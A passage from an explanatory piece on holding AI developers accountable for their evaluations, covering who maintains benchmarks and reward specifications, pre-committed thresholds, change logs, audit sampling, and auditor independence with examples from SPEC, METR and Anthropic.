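| Public benchmark | Its maintainer, or any body that keeps a public list | A panel on which the measured companies have no vote | Reasons, versions and old scores |
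| Internal safety test | The developer, which also gives up the claim | An outside auditor | Results and a log of changes; the auditor also sees sample questions |
| Reward specification | The developer | A team that doesn't depend on the model's release date, with later checks by an auditor | A summary of major changes; the auditor also sees sample answers |

Before testing a model, a developer can write down which result would trigger action, what the action would be and who would take it. This makes it harder to find excuses later. The developer has to specify the calculation as well as the threshold, because even the choice of starting point affected whether Anthropic's progress counted as having more than doubled in speed.

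A log of changes does the same for revisions. Each entry should give the date, the old and new definitions, the reason, the person who decided, and how the same saved answers score under both versions. At SPEC, the steering committee has to approve a code change if even one committee member thinks it could affect scores. SPEC also warns that small changes can add up until new results are no longer comparable with old ones, in which case it may rename the score. A developer that makes 20 harmless-looking edits to a rubric should compare the latest version with the first as well as with the previous one.

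An auditor can check such a log by sampling it. If a developer made 200 changes to its reward specification in a year and 20 lacked proper justification, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The auditor would also need a way to find unlogged changes, such as comparing the log with the files used in training.

An auditor's independence depends on its contract with the company. METR published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, but Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. A stronger contract would let the auditor choose which measures to examine, see the ones the company has dropped, and publish its conclusions without the company's consent. The auditor would need consent only to publish test questions and security details.
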